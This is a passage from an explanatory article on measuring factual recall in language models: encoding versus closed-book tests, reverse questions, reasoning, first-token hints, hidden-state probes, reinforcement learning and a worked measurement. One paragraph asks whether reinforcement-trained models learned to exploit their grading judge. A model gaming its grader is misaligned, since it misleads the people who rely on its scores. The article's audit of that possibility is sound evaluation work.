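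| Question in context | The same passage, ending in a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Two direct questions | A question about the bassist, in two wordings | Bobby Paterson |
| Two reverse questions | A question about the band that Paterson helped to form, in two wordings | Love and Money |

As before, a model passes a task if more than half of its eight answers are correct (*g* > 0.5). If $E_f$ is the set of two tasks with the passage and $Q_f$ the set of four questions without it, then

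$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E_f$$

$$\text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

The researchers always test encoding with reasoning turned off, because a model that reasons might work out the answer from other facts. They test knowledge both with and without reasoning.

This rule widens the gap between the two scores, because a fact counts as "encoded" if the model passes either of two tasks, but as "known" only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose all six tasks were equally hard and a model passed each one 90% of the time, independently. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts would count as encoded, but only 0.9⁴ = 66% as known.

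In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, so the effect is usually smaller, but still large. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, but all four questions for only about 65%. Counting only the direct questions would roughly halve its recall failures. Requiring all four correct answers makes sense if knowing a fact means being able to use it in either direction. The direct questions are fairer for a comparison with perplexity, because both measure prediction in the order of the text.

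### When the passage gives the answer away

The main objection to this test is that a model may infer a fact from the passage without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that the preceding text should not reveal, but had no control model that had never seen the passages. Such a model would be hard to find, since nearly all developers train their models on Wikipedia.

The results for smaller models give a rough upper limit on how many answers a model could infer from the passage. With the passage in the prompt, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 passed at least one of the two tasks for 42.9% of facts, so a model of its ability could infer at most that share. A stronger model could infer more, but even the 27-billion-parameter version failed both tasks for about 23% of facts, so a competent reader evidently can't infer every answer from the passages.

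Someone who trains a model on a document can run the missing control by giving the same passage and question to the model as it was before training, or to a copy trained on unrelated text. Take the questions that the trained model failed closed-book. Let *T* be the share it answers correctly with the passage up to the answer, and *C* the share that the control answers correctly with the same help. If the trained model can infer unencoded facts as often as the control can, then $T = e + (1-e)C$, where *e* is the share it has encoded. This gives

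$$e = \frac{T - C}{1 - C}$$

For example, if *T* is 60% and *C* is 30%, the model has encoded about 43% of the facts it failed to recall, not 60%. The same control works for the other kinds of help described below.

Even a fact that passes this control may not be linked to its subject. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography model had linked a person's employer to other details instead of the person's name, so a prompt containing only the name might never elicit the employer. Under Calderon and colleagues' definitions, the model's wrong answers would still be recall failures, which suggests that a better prompt could elicit the facts.

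Failing both tasks also doesn't prove that a fact is absent from the model. But the tasks seem to detect most facts that a model can readily use, since fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without reasoning but not encoded.

### Results for 13 models

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without reasoning, and graded about 4.5 million answers. The models date from 2025, so the figures describe an earlier generation than the strongest models of late 2026. Results for five of them, as percentages of all facts, were:

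| Model | Encoded, known without reasoning | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, known only with reasoning | Not encoded, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

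Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but its results section and Calderon and colleagues' later summary give the higher range, which matches the table.) Even with reasoning, 11–12% of facts were encoded but not known.

Gemini 3 Pro had therefore encoded 87% of the facts it still failed, and GPT-5 had encoded 75%, compared with 13% for the smallest Gemma model. Calderon and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds. Even when they required *g* to be above 0.99, the strongest models counted as encoding nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of their errors.

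They conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. In the Gemma 3 family, facts that were encoded but not known without reasoning rose from about 14% of all facts in the smallest model to 40% in the largest. But the smallest model encoded so few facts that it had little to recall. Among encoded facts, the share known without reasoning rose from about 6% to 47%. By that measure, recall improved greatly with size, even though the larger model was presumably tested on harder facts.

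### Rare facts, reverse questions and wording

Rare facts can be much harder to recall than popular ones, even when a model has encoded them. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough guide to how common a fact is, and compared the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

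They take this to mean that rarity now affects recall more than storage. That is true in percentage points, but encoding rates close to 100% leave little room for a difference. The share of facts not encoded was 11 times as high for rare facts as for popular ones, while the share of encoded facts not recalled was only 2.4 times as high. Rare facts are still harder to store, but this model encoded and did not recall about 35% of them, and failed to encode only 5.5%.

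Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 answered both reverse questions correctly for 74.0% of the facts it had encoded, compared with 82.9% for the direct ones. The encoding tasks have the same answers as the direct questions, so counting only encoded facts could favour the direct questions, but the pattern remained when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded. The gap is far smaller than in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, where reversed accuracy was almost zero. Many Wikipedia facts probably also appear elsewhere in the opposite order, unlike the invented facts in that experiment, which appeared in only one order.

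The researchers made 104 comparisons of pass rates on the original questions and their everyday rewordings, across all the models with and without reasoning, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Wording could still matter for individual facts, because a model could fail some only in the original wording and an equal number only in the rewording, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Both versions also named the subject clearly, which not every real question does.

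### Recognising an answer in a list

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise an answer that it fails to produce. WikiProfile has a four-option version of each direct and reverse question. In this format, the reverse questions were easier than the direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have linked the two items in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a recall problem.

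Answer options can also help a model that lacks the fact. The reverse question about Love and Money asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is "Friends Again", which can be ruled out from the question alone. If reverse questions tend to have wrong options that are easier to rule out, they will look easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

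Repeated sampling doesn't remove lucky guesses either. The researchers shuffled the options so that the correct answer appeared twice in each position, which prevents a model from passing by always choosing "B". But a model might still choose the same option all eight times, wherever it appears, because that option sounds more plausible. If the four options were equally likely to be correct, that choice would be right for one question in four. A recognition test therefore needs a score from a control model that never saw the document.

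Berglund and colleagues give a reason for caution about the wider conclusion. They compared correct names with random ones, which is also a kind of recognition test, and found no sign that the models had linked the items in the reverse direction. WikiProfile's results may instead reflect facts that appeared in both orders in the models' training data.

### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

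In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known without it. It recovered far fewer of the facts that were not encoded; the paper gives the range as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. For example, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

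None of these facts takes several steps to work out, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. Most of the models trained to reason became more consistently correct when they did so. If reasoning only made the eight answers more varied, it would give more chances of a correct one, but that would produce occasional successes rather than consistent ones. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers prompted to reason step by step, became more likely to get an answer right at least once but less likely to get it right nearly every time. Training in reasoning may account for the difference, although these models also differ in size and training data.

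Reasoning may instead let the model infer the answer from related facts. Calderon and colleagues think better recall is the simpler explanation, since reasoning helped mainly with encoded facts. But they accept that inference could produce some of this pattern too, because a model that lacks one fact about a subject may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested what reasoning adds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 mostly one-step questions, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@*k* for every model on both sets, often by more as *k* increased, up to the maximum of 100. Questions labelled as complex didn't benefit more than simple ones, though there were too few complex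 questions for a precise comparison.

Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Each token a model processes takes another pass through the network, which can continue work on the answer in the hidden states. To test this effect without useful reasoning content, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

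With ordinary reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9%, so filler seems to account for most of the gain on a single attempt. Over many attempts, ordinary reasoning did clearly better than filler. Longer filler didn't close that gap, and on SimpleQA Verified it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The other benefit comes from related facts that the model writes down as it reasons. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning and removed any that gave the answer. With reasoning turned off, the model did much better when given the remaining facts than when given filler of similar length.

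The example also shows that an answer can combine recall with inference. Once the first nine kings are listed, the model only has to recall who came next, which is a different fact from the one in the question. A correct answer after reasoning is therefore good evidence that the weights contain useful information, but weaker evidence that they contain the exact fact in the source text.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts stated in each reasoning trace. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one error. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably cause more errors in both the traces and the answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared traces for the same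 question. They did not insert false facts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the errors in the traces caused the wrong answers.

A score with reasoning is still a lower bound on what the model can recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They found that the models did not reason in the way that best helped recall unless prompted to think step by step. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers also improved the models' recall.

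### Supplying the first token

A smaller hint is the first token of the answer. In the *Oppenheimer* example, a tester could start the model's reply with "Jennifer" and see whether the model adds "Lame".

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried this with 16 open models from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They used three English question sets and left out questions whose reference answer was a single token, since the hint would then be the whole answer. Results for some of the models were:

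| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The first row shows the lowest share of errors corrected, and the second row shows the highest. All but the three weakest models corrected between 40% and 50% of their errors, and larger models corrected about the same share as mid-sized ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a hint of only the first token corrected more errors than all longer hints combined.

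The hint worked best when the correct first token had already ranked high without it. Averaged over the 16 models, the hint corrected 65.5% of errors in which that token had ranked second to fifth, and 30.3% of errors in which it had ranked below 1,000th.

The researchers also started the reply with other text. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. A general opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried the most probable wrong token, using only questions where the model had at least one such candidate. On these questions in TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.3% without a hint, 86.1% with the correct token and 51.7% with the wrong one.

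These controls show that starting the reply for the model doesn't help by itself. They don't show that the correct token works by prompting recall, because a wrong start makes a correct answer unlikely even if the model has stored it. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that someone who is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" could guess Paris.

A longer token also reveals more of the answer. On the English questions, the benefit grew with the number of characters in the first token. It was smaller in Russian and Arabic, where that token is often a single letter. Scores from models with different tokenizers are therefore not strictly comparable.

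To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer and swapped their hints. A question whose answer is Paris might be given "P" once and then "L", the hint for a question whose answer is London. They used only questions where the correct token was not among the model's top candidates. In the main comparison, the model gave the correct and incorrect tokens similar probabilities before it received either one. If a hint only narrowed the choice to certain letters, the model should continue with equal confidence after both.

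The four models tested were more confident after the correct token than after the incorrect one in 60.0% (Gemma 3 12B) to 66.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Every token served as the correct hint for one question and the incorrect hint for another, so the difference can't come from some tokens being easier to continue.

This is evidence that the models often hold some information about the right answer, but not necessarily the fact itself. A model may have learned only that the early Olympics took place mainly in Western Europe, or that a film's director is likely to have a Korean name. Either could lead it to favor the correct continuation. Giving both hints to a model that never saw the source text would show how much of the preference comes from such general knowledge.

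Sok and colleagues also compared the hint with reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 16 reasoned answers was right for 77% of the errors that the hint corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. They describe success in any of the 16 attempts as Calderon and colleagues' test for an encoded fact, but that test is much stricter. It excludes reasoning, supplies the original passage and requires more than half of the answers to be correct. The overlap shows that the hint and reasoning tend to help with the same questions, some of which may be easier to guess.

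First-token hints are useful for diagnosis, but they require the tester to know the correct answer. The researchers tried to avoid this requirement by having Llama 3.1 8B complete an answer starting with each of 36 characters, A to Z and 0 to 9. At least one of the 36 answers was correct for 64.2% of questions. But choosing the most probable answer raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%, because the model usually gave its original wrong answer the highest probability.

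## Looking for answers the model never gives

The test with 36 first characters showed that a model can produce the correct answer and still rate a wrong one higher. A tester who suspects a recall failure therefore has to collect other answers and check whether anything in the model favours the correct one.

### Sampling many answers

The simplest way to collect other answers is to ask the same question many times with sampling turned on. If the correct answer has probability *p* in each sample, the chance that it never appears in *n* samples is $(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 samples, that chance is 37% for an answer with a probability of 0.1% and under 1% for an answer with a probability of 0.5%. An answer that never appears is therefore very unlikely to be given, but not necessarily impossible.

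In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues found at least one correct answer among 1,000 samples for 44.3% of questions, averaged over three models. Greedy decoding answered about half that share correctly.

Some of those samples were probably correct by chance. A model that has learned only the names of the big record labels will sometimes produce the right one in 1,000 samples. A tester can estimate how often this happens by drawing the same number of samples from a model that never trained on the source text.

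### Ranking the candidates

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. For a question *q*, let *A* be the set of correct answers, *W* the set of plausible wrong ones, and *S* a score that the tester computes from the model. Then

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}[S(q,a) > S(q,w)]$$

The last term is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so *K* is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the score puts in the right order. Random scores give a *K* of 0.5 on average. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one.

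Suppose a model gives these invented probabilities to five answers to "Who edited Oppenheimer?":

| Answer | Correct? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Smith | No | 0.40 |
| Jennifer Lame | Yes | 0.15 |
| Lame | Yes | 0.05 |
| Christopher Nolan | No | 0.01 |
| Hoyte van Hoytema | No | 0.004 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. Each correct answer scores higher than Nolan and van Hoytema but lower than Smith, who edited several of Nolan's earlier films. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so *K* is 0.67. The model would usually answer "Lee Smith", so it would get no credit for this question under closed-book accuracy. A stricter version, *K\**, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

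*K* depends heavily on the wrong answers in the list. Adding ten absurd ones would raise it to 0.92 without any change in the model. Gekhman and colleagues therefore took the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which tend to be the ones to which it assigns the highest probability.

They compared three scores based on the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of generating the whole answer, as in the table above. The second corrects this for length and equals $\exp(-L_a)$, the inverse of the answer's perplexity after the question. For the third, called P(True), they show the model the question and a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model says it is.

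### The Inside-Out experiment

For the fourth score, Gekhman and colleagues ran each question and candidate answer through the model, recorded its hidden state, and trained a linear classifier to predict from that state whether the answer was correct. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the classifier ranks answers better than all three output scores do.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, drawn from the same four types as in the judge audit described earlier. The same judge labelled the sampled answers. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it to the list of answers.

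The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions, almost all of which the model could already answer. For each question, they used the model's correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at a temperature of 2. They worried that mixing known and unknown questions would teach the classifier to detect whether the model knew the answer to a question, which doesn't help rank the possible answers to that question.

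One test question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Generation probability | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
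| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **0.375** | **0.625** | **1** |

Only the classifier ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, which is all that a perfect *K* requires. It still gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct and scored "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

The classifier had the highest average *K* for all three models on all four types of question. Its *K* was on average 40% higher than that of P(True), which was always the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages compare shares of correctly ordered pairs, so they do not mean that the models stored 40% more facts than they could state.

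For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where no sample contained a correct answer in any wording and the reference answer had a generation probability below 1%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. The counts in the judge audit suggest that each spouse question had over 200 distinct candidates, and a random order would put a single correct answer first in fewer than one in 200 such questions. Luck is a more plausible explanation for questions with only a few candidates.

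The classifier was much less useful for finding answers. When the researchers used it to choose among the 1,000 samples, accuracy was 23.7%, only 2.5 points above greedy decoding, even though the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions. Adding the reference answer to the samples raised accuracy to 32.0%, but someone who needs the model's answer wouldn't have the reference answer.

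### What the classifier may be reading

A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn a cue that correlates with correct answers but has little to do with the stored fact. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, argue that hidden states carry information about whether an answer is true, but their classifiers transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared the directions that classifiers learn from different datasets and likewise found that most had little in common, although those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions were close. There is apparently no general truth signal that would let a tester train a classifier on one task and use it on every other.

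Plausibility is the most obvious false cue. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, although half of them didn't follow. A classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid item scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, so random guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers removed the premises, the AUC was still 0.82, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself.

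Most of the information was also available without looking inside the model. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" separated the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. That preference was too high for all of them, so moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on the order of the scores, which the cut-off doesn't change.

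Villuri and colleagues also report a result that is more worrying for such experiments. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. The models were solving logic problems, and an incomplete proof is easier to spot than a wrong name in a factual answer. But the same check is easy to run on factual answers.

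Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly, and tested whether that model's hidden states worked better than another model's. On complete sets of factual questions, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well, because the models tended to fail the same questions. On questions that only one of the models answered correctly, a model's own states had a small but consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap to a perfect AUC. They had no such advantage in mathematics. So hidden states seem to contain some information about what a particular model can recall, but most of a classifier's success may come from recognising easy questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that hidden states add at most about three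 percentage points to predictions of correctness based on features of the prompt.

A more direct way to test the link to memory is to compare facts that a model has trained on with facts it hasn't. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Linear classifiers scored between 71 and 83 on questions drawn from the training data and between 51 and 64 on questions about later events. Training exposure seems to matter, but the true difference may be smaller. The researchers removed every later question that any of three models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts, but did not filter the training-data questions this way.

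Hidden states can also fail to reveal an error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, report that when a model retrieves incorrect knowledge, its hidden states largely overlap with those for correct answers. Results also depend on wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote true and false statements with typos, in unusual word order or in another language. The higher the perplexity of the rewritten statements, the worse classifiers separated true from false, even when trained on statements rewritten in the same way. A classifier may therefore fail because the fact was presented in an unfamiliar form.

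A tester can check the main alternatives as follows:

| What the classifier might use | Control |
|---|---|
| Facts in its own training questions | Train and test it on different facts |
| The difficulty of the question | Compare only answers to the same question |
| Information already in the output | Compare it with P(True) |
| How plausible the answer sounds | Give it the answer alone, or with another question |
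| Length, spelling or format | Train a second classifier on those features only |
| What any similar model would know | Use another model's hidden states |
| General knowledge, not the source text | Repeat the test on the model before it trained on the text |

The design of *Inside-Out* covers the first three rows. Plausibility matters most for its result about answers the model never gave. In those cases, the reference answer was the only candidate that came from a database rather than the model's samples. A classifier might favour it because it is a well-formed name among many odd ones. To test this, a researcher could take the correct answer from a different question of the same type, add it to the candidates, and count how often the classifier ranks it first. If that happened for around 9% of questions, the paper's result would be little evidence of hidden knowledge.

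### Rewarding rare correct answers

If a model has encoded an answer but rarely gives it, further training might make the answer more likely. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tried this with reinforcement learning. For each training question, the model wrote five short answers without reasoning, and a judge gave each a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all five answers were wrong, none had an above-average reward, so the model learned nothing from that question.

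The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers compared reinforcement learning with ordinary training on the reference answers, and with repeated training on correct answers that the model had sampled itself. Averaged over the three models, closed-book accuracy was:

| Test questions | Before | Reference answers | Own correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
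| TriviaQA | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions | 24.8% | 26.2% | 29.7% | 39.1% |
| PopQA | 20.5% | 25.8% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 27% in relative terms. It also helped larger models, with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 rising from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Without this training, taking the most common of a model's 32 answers raised accuracy only marginally, and prompting the model to reason helped less than reinforcement learning did. Training on one dataset also raised accuracy on others, except where SimpleQA was involved.

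On PopQA, however, ordinary training on reference answers achieved about four-fifths of the gain, so most of the benefit there doesn't seem to depend on rewarding rare correct samples.

The most useful training questions were the ones the model seemed unable to answer. Before training, the model gave no correct answer in 128 samples to about 18% of the training questions, yet training on these alone produced 83% of the full gain on average. A correct answer with a probability of 0.5% has about a 53% chance of not appearing in 128 samples. Over eight training passes with five answers each, the model would still have about an 18% chance of giving it at least once, and a reward then makes it more likely.

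### Did the training add new facts?

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing knowledge easier to recall and does not add facts. This is hard to establish for the training questions, because a model that correctly guesses the name of someone's spouse by chance receives a reward and may learn a fact it never had.

The stronger evidence comes from test questions. The researchers removed any that asked about the same fact as a training question, so the rewards could not have taught those answers directly. Among the test questions the model originally failed, training fixed about 52% of those where 9–16 of 128 samples had been correct, compared with 6–13% of those where none had been. With 256 samples per question, the untrained models came close to matching the trained ones, so the models could already produce most of the answers before training.

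A model can produce the correct answer in one of 256 samples without having stored it, because it has so many chances to guess. Training could also have taught the models to guess better, for example by choosing the most common answer for each type of question. Testing on invented facts, or on facts from after the models' cutoff, would show how much accuracy rises when there is nothing to recall. Accuracy didn't rise on SimpleQA, which suggests that training doesn't improve guesses on every kind of question, but those questions may be harder to guess.

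The judge may also account for part of the gain. Yang and colleagues checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, and found that the judge never accepted a wrong one. They take the rise in its agreement with people, from 89% to 95%, as evidence that the models had not learned to exploit the judge. But the judge wrongly rejected 11 correct answers before training and five after. In these samples, accuracy rose by 14 points when graded by the judge and by eight when graded by people.

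The correction from the section on scoring is based on an audit of Llama and Qwen on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the judge's figures rose by an average of 11.5 points after training. Of the rejections checked, 20% (11 of 55) were wrong before training and 12% (5 of 41) after. Correcting for these errors reduces the gain to about 5.5 points. Because the sample is small, the standard error is about four points, so the true gain could be close to the reported one or much smaller. A few hundred more human labels would settle the question.

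The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that training models on some facts made them more likely to give correct answers about others, even though the training didn't teach those answers directly. It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from recall and how much from better guessing or clearer wording.

### Retraining with held-out facts

The same problem arises when a tester briefly trains a model on question–answer pairs to see what it knows. Higher accuracy on the training questions proves nothing, since the training supplied the answers. The standard test uses held-out facts:

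1. Divide the facts in the source text at random into two groups, and keep facts that reveal one another in the same group.
2. Train the model briefly on questions about one group.
3. Ask about the other group before and after this training.
4. Do the same with a copy of the model that never trained on the source text.

The fourth step shows how much the model gains from learning the answer format or the most common answers. Suppose the model that trained on the text improves from 28% to 45% on the held-out questions, a gain of 17 points, while the copy improves from 9% to 14%, a gain of 5. Then about 12 of the model's 17 points probably come from better recall of the text. If both had gained 17 points, the retraining would have revealed nothing about what the model learned from the text.

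Training a model on some facts sometimes helps it recall others. Training on half of Wu and colleagues' memorised name pairs greatly improved recall of the other half. But when Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person only one biography, training on questions about half the people did little for questions about the rest. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, ordinary training on reference answers quickly raised accuracy on the training questions but barely changed it on the held-out ones, so the training mostly taught the model new answers.

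If retraining doesn't help with held-out facts, the facts may still be in the weights but linked to the wrong cues, as they were in Allen-Zhu and Li's model.

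## A complete worked measurement and how to report it

This invented example uses the checks described so far in the order a tester would need them. A team continues pretraining a language model on 80 short news reports, all published after the model's cutoff. The team keeps a copy of the model from before this training (the "untrained model") and sets aside 80 similar reports as held-out documents.

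### From 400 questions to 340 facts

A separate model drafts 400 questions, five for each report. Two readers apply the filtering protocol and remove 60 as ambiguous. The remaining 340 questions each test a different fact, an average of 4.25 per report.

Before running the test, the team finalizes the wording of its prompts using questions about other documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tuning prompts on the final test questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

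Both models then do three tasks for each fact, with reasoning turned off and one greedy answer per task. They answer the question with the report in the prompt, complete the report from the point just before the answer, and answer the question closed-book. A model judge grades everything. With so few questions, two people can audit the judge by checking every closed-book verdict. The results are:

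| Measure | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the 80 reports | 8.400 | 1.020 |
| Answered with the document | 316 (92.9%) | 323 (95.0%) |
| Completed in the original context | 119 (35.0%) | 306 (90.0%) |
| Answered closed-book, exact match | 12 (3.5%) | 102 (30.0%) |
| Answered closed-book, audited judge | 17 (5.0%) | 129 (37.9%) |

On the held-out reports, perplexity falls only from 8.5 to 8.1 and closed-book accuracy stays near 5%, so adapting to the style of the reports explains little of the improvement. The trained model answers all but 17 questions when it has the report, so faulty questions are not the main cause of the closed-book errors.

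### The two-by-two table

The totals don't show whether the 129 facts the model answered are among the 306 it completed. For that, the team has to match the results fact by fact:

| Trained model | Answered closed-book | Not answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 122 | 184 | 306 |
| Not completed | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 129 | 211 | 340 |

For each of these groups, the team also counts how many facts the untrained model had completed or answered, and how many questions the trained model failed even with the document:

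| Trained model's result | Facts | Untrained model completed | Untrained model answered | Trained model failed with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed and answered | 122 | 50 | 14 | 1 |
| Completed, not answered | 184 | 64 | 2 | 7 |
| Answered, not completed | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 27 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

The model can produce the 122 facts in the first row both inside the report and in answer to a question. The training can't be credited with all of them, because the untrained model already answered 14. A correct answer to one question also doesn't show that the model can answer the reverse question.

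Of the model's 211 wrong answers, 184 (87%) were about facts that it completed correctly in the passage. These look like recall failures, but the model may not have stored all 184, so a better prompt might not recover them all. The untrained model completed 64 of them from the same text, so the passage may contain enough clues to guess those answers.

The correction for inference from the passage uses all 211 questions that the trained model failed. With the passage, the trained model completed 184 of these facts and the untrained model completed 68 (64 + 4). The estimated share that the trained model has encoded is therefore

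$$e = \frac{184 - 68}{211 - 68} = 0.81$$

or about 171 facts. If the untrained model had instead completed 160 of the 184 and none of the 27, the estimate would have been 47%, or about 99 facts, although the trained model's own table would look exactly the same. A stricter count includes only the 120 facts that the trained model completed and the untrained model did not.

The model may have linked even these facts to the surrounding text rather than to the subject of the question. It also failed on seven of the 184 with the document in the prompt. Since it could complete those seven facts, the question or the reference answer is probably flawed.

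The seven facts that the model answered but did not complete more likely reflect lucky guesses or grading errors than knowledge the model hasn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues attribute their few cases of this kind to sampling noise or grader errors. A chat model may also continue a sentence sensibly without stating the fact, so they included a second encoding task that ends the same passage with a question. The team should read all seven answers.

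There is no sign that the model stored the last 27 facts, but they may still be in its weights. The model also failed nine of these questions when it was given the document, so those questions may be faulty. The other 18 facts, about 5% of the total, are the best candidates for facts the model did not learn.

### How scoring and filtering change the gap

The gap here is the share of facts completed minus the share answered closed-book. Suppose the trained model completes 54 of the 60 ambiguous items, but answers only seven of them closed-book according to the judge and two by exact match. The team could then have reported any of these results:

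| Questions | Closed-book scoring | Completed | Answered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340, filtered | Audited judge | 90.0% | 37.9% | 52.1 points |
| 340, filtered | Exact match | 90.0% | 30.0% | 60.0 points |
| 400, unfiltered | Audited judge | 90.0% | 34.0% | 56.0 points |
| 400, unfiltered | Exact match | 90.0% | 26.0% | 64.0 points |

Leaving in the ambiguous questions and scoring by exact match alone adds almost 12 points to the gap without any change in the model. Ambiguous questions widen the gap because the completion task includes the passage, which resolves the ambiguity, and the closed-book task doesn't.

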